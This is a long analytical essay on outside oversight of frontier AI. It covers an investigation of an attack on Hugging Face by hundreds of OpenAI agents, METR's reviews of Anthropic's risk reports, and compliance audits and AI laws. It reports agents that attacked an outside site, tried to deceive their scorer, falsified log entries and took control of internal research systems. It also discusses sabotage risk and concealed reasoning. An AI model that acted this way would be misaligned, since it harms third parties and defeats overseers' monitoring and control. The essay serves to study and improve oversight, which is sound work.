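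Researchers would need an experiment to tell whether the tasks or the training was the main cause of the attacks. They could give the same model only solvable tasks, and give the original tasks to a model that had never been rewarded for cheating. If the attacks stopped only in the first case, the main cause would be the tasks, and if they stopped only in the second, it would be the training. A broader question, such as "What caused this behaviour?", would have given the investigators a reason to run this experiment, although they would also have needed access to the model.

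### Where the two reports differ

According to Forlini, OpenAI's report had 37 pages and the outside report 91. OpenAI's covers the period from May to the clean-up in late July, as well as the causes and the planned fixes. The outside report examines one week in much more detail. Forlini criticised OpenAI for not publishing the prompt that its researchers gave the agents. The outside report at least describes the instructions, because its mandate included a question about them.

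The reports disagree about the agents' motives and about concealment. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) acknowledges in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the inquiry, that some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks. The investigators' account of the main motive is nonetheless more convincing than OpenAI's, because it rests on a near-complete set of transcripts and because the agents already had a way to produce the answers. It is also more worrying, because keeping solutions off the internet would remove a reason to steal them but would not stop agents from trying to deceive whatever is judging them.

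OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had observed to falsify these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, and all of these entries were small and obvious tests. Perhaps OpenAI's reviewers were looking at different logs, or didn't count the tests. Either side could have settled this quickly by asking the other, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's text before publication.

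OpenAI called the attack an "outlier", but it had excluded from the investigation's mandate the question of whether the attack was part of a pattern. METR had already documented 44 incidents at leading developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. California's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. An attack by 700 agents may well be exceptional in scale, but an inquiry into the pattern might have concluded that it was a severe case of a common problem.

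The report also contains reassuring claims about safeguards that nobody outside OpenAI has tested. One is that OpenAI's current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That could easily be true, but OpenAI designed the system after learning what to look for. A fairer test would be whether it catches the next incident, which may look different.

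### How good a precedent is it?

The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at list prices, which they needed for the analysis. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, though it had agreed from the start to let them describe the scope and terms in general. They reported that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, after a private version had included more than 100, so they paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

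In a footnote on their incentives, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They said this influenced their judgment calls while they were drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. It probably affected the report's tone more than its numbers.

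Critics on LessWrong thought the terms were far too restrictive. One objected to the size of the team, the short period, the closed list of questions and the lack of access to the main model, and compared the inquiry to the review of Sam Altman's dismissal. Another argued that nobody could call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite the investigators next time. This critic praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such terms.

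The comparison with the Altman review is unfair because OpenAI published only a short summary of that review. The outside report on the attack lists its questions, omissions, missing data and its authors' mixed incentives, so readers can see the limits of its conclusions. It also contradicts OpenAI's report on two points, which would be surprising if the company had dictated it. Its main findings on the seven questions deserve a good deal of trust.

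The criticism of the scope is stronger. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". It is an excellent precedent for giving investigators access to raw records, letting them return when the evidence is thin, and publishing the limits, but a bad one for letting the company under investigation set the dates, veto questions and add one of its own. The next developer with an embarrassing incident could copy those terms and cite METR's praise. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gave her personal view that the attack was a major warning and might be the last that people get. If she is right, leaving only the company to investigate what in training caused the attack was a serious omission.

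OpenAI's staff may also be more guarded with future investigators. The team had praised the researchers who talked to them as forthcoming. About five weeks after the report appeared, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, its technical contact for the inquiry.

One of the critics wanted something like the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The board chooses its own questions and can compel evidence. Airlines and manufacturers help gather the facts, but they don't help write the analysis. No such body exists for AI, so the questions the investigation left out have gone to authorities with other purposes. The investigators had agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. That question is now part of California's lawsuit, in which a judge will consider it only as far as the state's consumer and nuisance laws require.

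## What does it mean when an outside reviewer agrees with a company's risk report?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to work out for themselves what had happened. Someone who reviews a risk report starts from a conclusion the company has already written down, along with its reasons. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and it is easy to hear that METR agreed with one and take this as an endorsement of the company. But a reviewer can agree with any of four claims:

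- The conclusion is true.
- The company's argument supports the conclusion.
- The company followed its own policy.
- The policy is good enough.

Each claim can be true even if the next one is false. Suppose a ferry company publishes a report concluding that its oldest ferry is safe for the winter.

| What holds | What fails | How this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is true | The argument supports it | The ferry is sound, but the company's only evidence is that the crew feel safe on it |
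| The argument supports the conclusion | The company followed its policy | An engineer surveyed the hull and found it sound, but only in November, and the company's rules required a survey by September |
| The company followed its policy | The policy is good enough | The company surveyed the hull on schedule, but its schedule allows 20 years between surveys |

People exposed to the risk today mainly want the report's conclusion to be true. People who will rely on the company's next report should care more about the argument and the policy, because a bad method that led to a true conclusion this time may lead to a false one next time.

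### The pilot report of 2025

METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was a forerunner of these reviews. METR tested the model itself but also asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions that an outsider couldn't check. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

Two months later, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by its models was "very low, but not fully negligible". They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They described the report as practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous AI, so there were not yet many requirements to meet or violate.

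METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and nine ways they might cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic based its case on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

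METR saw an unredacted draft, a critical review by Anthropic's own staff, and some internal test data. It also had Anthropic fill in a checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It completed only one such interview before publishing and found no substantial inconsistencies.

The checklist led to an important correction. One item concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which developers read to catch bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to leave it out and act on it anyway. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised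 parts of its report.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems METR raised, and significant issues fell from six to three. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without reasoning about them in writing, so Anthropic's tests could miss them. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

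METR endorsed the risk report's conclusion and, with reservations, its argument. But METR had to take some facts on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing went into each new model. Much of the reassurance also came from Opus 4's incompetence, which was a good reason in 2025 but would stop being one as models improved.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again found the risk low, according to Pulse Augur, but worried that the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

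### A true conclusion with a weak argument

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered automated research and development (R&D). The fear is that an AI able to do research by itself could advance work on weapons or more powerful AI faster than society could respond. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

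METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agreed with the report's conclusion, but METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher at the company. METR found several faults with the survey:

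- The most reassuring answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
- Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, but not the others, some of whom could have misread the question in the opposite direction.
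- The survey opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a higher danger level, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers.
- People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five, though it had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but METR objected that research could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. METR was therefore "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

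METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research independently in the fields that mattered, and the public had used the model for months with no credible report that it had automated any of them. This is good evidence, but most of it arrived after February. Anthropic had published its conclusion relying largely on a survey that couldn't establish it. METR's agreement in May shows that Anthropic was probably right, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good grounds when it published.

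METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is likely to change METR's view of the key conclusion. So an argument could fail completely without having a critical issue, if METR knew from outside evidence that the conclusion was true. METR found no critical issues in the February section, but wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some issues critical.

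In response, Anthropic corrected one error. It had written that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) published two reviews. The review of the original text listed this error as a significant issue, and the other omitted it because Anthropic was expected to fix the wording. The correction made the report more accurate but did not strengthen its argument, because the survey still couldn't distinguish 1% from 45%.

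### The August report and a review from the document alone

Anthropic published its next report, a 186-page document covering models up to 15 July, in August 2026. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because its best tests were no longer informative.

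On 20 October, METR published a review of the misalignment section by Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company built its case from eight numbered claims. Outsiders can challenge some of these, such as the claim that Anthropic had considered enough kinds of threat, by thinking of a threat that it missed. Others depend on facts inside the company, such as how likely its monitoring is to stop a model that misbehaves while Anthropic's staff are using it.

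A reviewer who sees only the document can test the reasoning but has to accept most of those facts. In the pilot review, METR discovered the problem with Anthropic's training only by asking follow-up questions. Hands-on access can uncover more. In March 2026 a member of METR's staff finished three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and, as METR's *Updates* records, discovered several new weaknesses. Reading a 186-page document, however carefully, is unlikely to reveal a weakness that its writers don't know about.

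### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR had much better access for its next piece of work. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not try out the unreleased models themselves.

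On 5 November METR published its own assessment and a review of the August report's section on automated research. In the assessment, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tasks were, and that most of those versions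 fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

The choice of models also mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to believe, and only Anthropic could supply their scores.

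Anthropic's staff thought AI was helping them far more than this. Their average estimate in informal polls was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are compatible. If AI made half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times as fast. A researcher who sets up experiments faster still has to wait for the computers to run them.

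Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The article left out the restriction to "well-specified tasks", which matters because these are the tasks that a computer can mark. METR was uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

### What METR said about the August report

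In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

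METR was right about this. The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it presented an open question as settled. The question mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold.

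These findings are consistent, because a good early warning comes before the danger. A car's fuel light comes on while there is still petrol in the tank, and a driver who ignores it may still get home safely, but has ignored a warning. In February Anthropic had written that if it became less confident that its models couldn't automate research, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive. So crossing such a threshold may oblige the company to do more work even if nobody is in danger yet.

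METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled doesn't by itself show that Anthropic was wrong in August. METR measured the speed-up from all causes, while Anthropic's sentence concerned only the part due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If so, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7 to reach 2. METR's figure was also for October, not July. But nobody can measure these numbers precisely enough to be confident whether AI's factor was above or below two, so METR called it plausible but not certain that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not carry out the assessment, as thinking that the threshold had already been crossed.

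Anthropic's first reply came from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy. He wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". Five days after METR's publications, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR can therefore claim to have been right about the threshold by November, but Anthropic did not concede crossing it by July.

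McCandlish also accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could help other developers go faster. The cuts included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. METR wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions more harmful, because experts could reasonably disagree with METR's reading of the hidden evidence, and nobody outside can give a second opinion. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer cuts but thought them acceptable in exchange for the report, and backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence.

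### What Anthropic had settled beforehand

In each of the four reviews below, Anthropic had fixed most of what METR could agree with before METR began.

| Review by METR | Anthropic's claim | Models covered | What METR saw beyond the public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Risk of sabotage is very low | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, checklist answers, one staff interview to check them |
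| May 2026 | Risk from automated research is very low | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Survey questions, some internal monitoring results, written answers |
| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misalignment is low | Models up to 15 July | The internal version of the report |
| 5 November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low | Models up to 15 July | Internal data and interviews from the eleven-week assessment |

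A reviewer can catch only the dangers covered by the sections it reviews. Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests, had contained a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap affected the company's rating for chemical and biological weapons, which METR did not review. METR had said in its May review that it lacked expertise in such weapons, so leaving that section to others was sensible. But a reader who knew only that METR had agreed with parts of the report might wrongly assume that METR had checked the filters.

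The choice of which models to cover can make a review out of date before it appears. METR noted that its May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's February argument covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, which was more capable. Most people who read in May that the risk was very low would have wanted to know about the company's strongest model.

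Phrases such as "very low" are imprecise. Two reviewers might both use the phrase while having in mind chances of a catastrophe that differ tenfold, or might agree that the chance is one in a thousand but disagree about whether that is "very low". METR's pilot review called the risk from Opus 4 "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body. It would be easier to tell whether a reviewer agreed with the company if both gave a range of probabilities, even a wide one.

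Anthropic also set the threshold it was judged against, and revised the one for automated research between its February and August reports. It may have had good reasons, since METR had criticised the old wording, which dealt with full automation, as too narrow a test. But a reviewer who checks whether a company has crossed its own threshold isn't judging whether that threshold is the right one. None of METR's four reviews was meant to assess whether Anthropic's policy was good enough, so the public shouldn't take METR's agreement as approval of the policy.

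METR controlled the methods and conclusions of the acceleration assessment, but Anthropic could still decline individual requests. According to Bot Mutiny, partway through the assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this yet. Anthropic may have found the check too much work or too revealing to competitors, but outsiders still have no independent figure for how much of its computing goes to safety.

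In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared an office building with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

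The November publications answer part of this criticism. METR contradicted the impression left by a sentence in Anthropic's public report. The point mattered to the company just before its stock market listing, and a captive reviewer would have avoided contradicting it. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. On staffing, METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But Gyges was right about authority, as the abandoned check on computing power shows. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

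### One question for four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR chose a question and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of judging a case that a company had made. It asked whether the AI agents that each company was using internally in February and March could start operating without permission, beyond the company's control. It concluded, in general terms, that agents could plausibly have started doing this on a small scale but would have struggled to keep it going if the company seriously tried to stop them.

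This approach avoids several of the problems above. No company could limit the question to its weaker models or to a threshold it had written for itself, and METR examined how a whole company used and supervised its agents as well as what one model could do. By asking the same question four times, METR could also notice dangers common to the industry, which companies have little reason to describe in their own reports.

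However, METR's question also had limits. It left out indirect ways AI could undermine human control, such as quietly skewing the advice or research people rely on, which might do a lot of harm even if the AI never escaped supervision. The companies also took part voluntarily, so developers with weaker safeguards could stay out. The answer applied only to the agents of that spring. Less than four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together, and others took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

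## What does passing a compliance audit show?

METR chose the question it put to the four companies. An auditor seldom chooses the question, because someone else has written the requirement she checks. How much the public learns from a pass depends on what the requirement leaves out and how thoroughly the auditor checked.

### What an auditor may sign

The accounting profession divides this work into three types, and its standards set what an auditor may write after each. Suppose an AI developer has promised to check, before releasing any new version of its models, whether that version would help someone make a biological weapon, and hires an auditor to look into this.

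| Engagement | What the auditor does | What she may write |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed procedures | Only the steps the client has listed | We looked for the test logs of 20 releases and found 19 |
| Limited assurance | Mainly interviews and a look through the records | Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company skipped its tests |
| Reasonable assurance | Enough checking for high, but not complete, confidence | In our opinion, the company ran the tests it promised, in all material respects |

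After agreed procedures, the auditor gives no opinion, so readers must decide whether one missing log matters. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that they found no sign of a problem. This sounds stronger than it is, since an auditor who barely looked would also find nothing. Only reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary audit of a company's accounts, allows the auditor to state that the developer complied.

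Even then, the auditor works from samples. Suppose the developer made 200 releases and skipped the test for 10 of them. An auditor who checks 20 releases at random has about a one in three chance of missing all 10. She would have to check 51 to bring that chance below 5%. And all three sentences could be true even if the test was so easy that a dangerous model would pass it.

### New York City's hiring algorithms

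New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or selects job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool picks 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's ratio is 0.8. The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex.

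A tool that picked applicants by lottery would select about the same share of every group, so its ratios would be close to 1 even though it would be useless to the employer. A tool that rejected everybody over 50 could have equally good ratios, because the audit doesn't cover age. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can satisfy the audit rule by publishing that number, although it might still lose a discrimination case.

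For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or heavily influence it, and each employer decides whether its own tool counts. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that has a biased tool and has chosen not to disclose it.

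The agency enforcing the law also found little non-compliance, identifying one case among the 32 companies it checked. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that his staff had reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Nobody had proved those cases, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The agency had received only two complaints in about two years, but that is weak evidence that employers were complying, since the Comptroller's staff found that the city's hotline misdirected three-quarters of their test calls about hiring tools.

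### Facebook's clean assessment

Facebook passed an outside privacy assessment, but this didn't protect its users. After a privacy case, the FTC ordered the company in 2012 to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked well enough in the two years to February 2017 to provide reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

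In December 2015, ten months into that period, The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, was using Facebook users' data, which a researcher had collected through a quiz app. The app could also read the profiles of users' friends, who had never installed it. Facebook later put the number of people affected at up to 87 million.

PwC could have reached its conclusion through careful work. It tested controls that Facebook had chosen and described. Facebook's rules had allowed apps to collect friends' data at the time, so collecting it broke no control. Passing the data to Cambridge Analytica did break the rules, but that happened outside Facebook's systems, so a test of internal controls was unlikely to detect it.

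In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook, alleging among other things that it had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The new order required future assessors to gather and test evidence themselves rather than rely mainly on what Facebook's managers told them. That was a sensible correction, but an assessor who gathers her own evidence can still miss a danger that the company's rules permit.

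### What the AI laws ask an outsider to check

Lawmakers have since had to decide what outsiders should check at the developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the law concerns the *frontier AI framework*, a document in which a developer explains how it will measure and limit the risk of catastrophe.

| Rule | What an outsider must check | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
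|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Nothing | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing | None | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | The riskiest models, with exceptions | Largely the developer's own limits on acceptable risk | Voluntary, for companies that sign |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework | "Substantially complied" | Audits start in January 2028 |
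| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Whether the developer followed its own framework | "Substantially complied" | A bill in Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk | A bill in Congress |

California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to DLA Piper (2025), they must also summarise their risk assessments for each new model and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could lawfully report that none were involved. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York amended its own law in March to follow California's closely. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's original bill would have required outside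 auditors, and that experts advising California had recommended third-party audits.

In September 2026 California passed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. The provisions described in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) regulate auditors. One law sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* makes the laws sound like a duty to have an audit, but California does not yet require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

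The European code lets developers of general-purpose AI show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that could cause the most widespread harm, signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators and, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, to give them adequate access, information and time. A signatory can do without them if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for suitable evaluators and finds none. These evaluators test a model but don't certify the company's overall compliance with the code, which the European Commission supervises.

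Illinois was the first American state to require a yearly audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and the California and New York acts have no equivalent.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids some of the problems of Facebook's assessments. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must describe her methods and any material departures from the rules. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's pollution audits had the same arrangement, and false reports were widespread. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the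 report within 30 days, and the attorney general receives the redacted version too.

### "Followed its framework" and "is safe"

The Illinois law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the developer sets its danger thresholds and protects its models from theft. It doesn't specify where the thresholds should be. A developer could set one so high that no model would reach it for years, publish it, follow it, and pass the audit. If a threshold later became inconvenient, the developer could change it and publish a justification within 30 days.

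An audit against a company's own framework still has value, because outsiders mostly can't check whether the company keeps its public promises. An auditor with access to release records could discover that the company skipped a test or overruled its safety staff. The Illinois law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor may therefore have to judge statements like the one about research speed in Anthropic's August report, which METR could challenge only after reading the private version. Judging such statements could be the most useful part of the audit.

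A clean audit might have revealed little about OpenAI's handling of the attack on Hugging Face. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's law, which limits "critical safety incidents" to narrow cases involving death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe. The Illinois definition is similar. So an auditor could have correctly reported that OpenAI had met its duty to notify the state, even if it never reported the attack.

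The European code has a similar gap. It sets reporting deadlines for two categories, security breaches and serious harm. OpenAI's agents also wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, and Constantin (2026) argues in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that this fits neither category.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would count any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical incident, even if no one was hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

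The bill also separates the two questions. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, a requirement worded almost the same as in Illinois. The largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. That organisation would have to report at least every six months and disclose any material limits on its scope or access. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back a bad one.

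A model with "adequate" protection could still be unsafe, because the bill defines the term as enough protection for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $500 billion a year and carry a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, a fifth of the benefits, so on a simple reading the developer passes. Over ten years, however, the chance of the disaster would be nearly 10%. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept that risk, and the bill would leave the judgement largely to a private organisation that the developer had picked.

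The licensing rules could also change what these organisations write. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives it a strong reason to look hard for weaknesses, but also a reason to list every conceivable one as a precaution, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

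None of this is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that the full House had not voted on any of the AI bills its committees had approved. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

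### Four levels of assurance

Auditors have little experience of judging AI developers, so the old terms "limited" and "reasonable" assurance don't tell a reader much about the work behind a verdict. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor would state the level along with her conclusion.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape the auditor |
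|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
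| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotage of the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-proof records confirm compliance even if the company tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

They recommended the first level for all frontier developers and the second as an early goal for the most advanced. The third level looked very difficult at the time, and the fourth looked impossible. So for now, even a good audit would mostly assume that the company wasn't trying to deceive the auditor. They also acknowledged that the first level wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

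Brundage and colleagues worry most about what they call *abstraction errors*, where an auditor is right about the part of a company she examined but readers wrongly apply her verdict to the whole company. An auditor might find a company's best-known product well controlled while a more dangerous research model runs inside the company with fewer safeguards. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed most of the danger. An audit can also go out of date within days if the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies, and conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

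Several contributors to the proposal have an interest in it because they work for organisations that test AI models. Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models. The levels are still clearly better than the single word "audited", because an auditor who uses them has to state what she could not have noticed.

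### Access, data and computing

Auditors usually ask for more access to a model's inner workings, and developers resist to protect their trade secrets. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues tested how much this access helps, compared with more data or more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, its level of access to a model's inner workings, and the number of queries it could make. Because they knew the right answers, they could measure how well each combination worked.

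| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small models | More questions and a larger auditor |
| Detect when a developer reports a false answer in place of the model's real one | 1,500 small models | Access to the model's inner workings |
| Detect when a language model is lying | Four large language models | The first step inside the model; further access added little |

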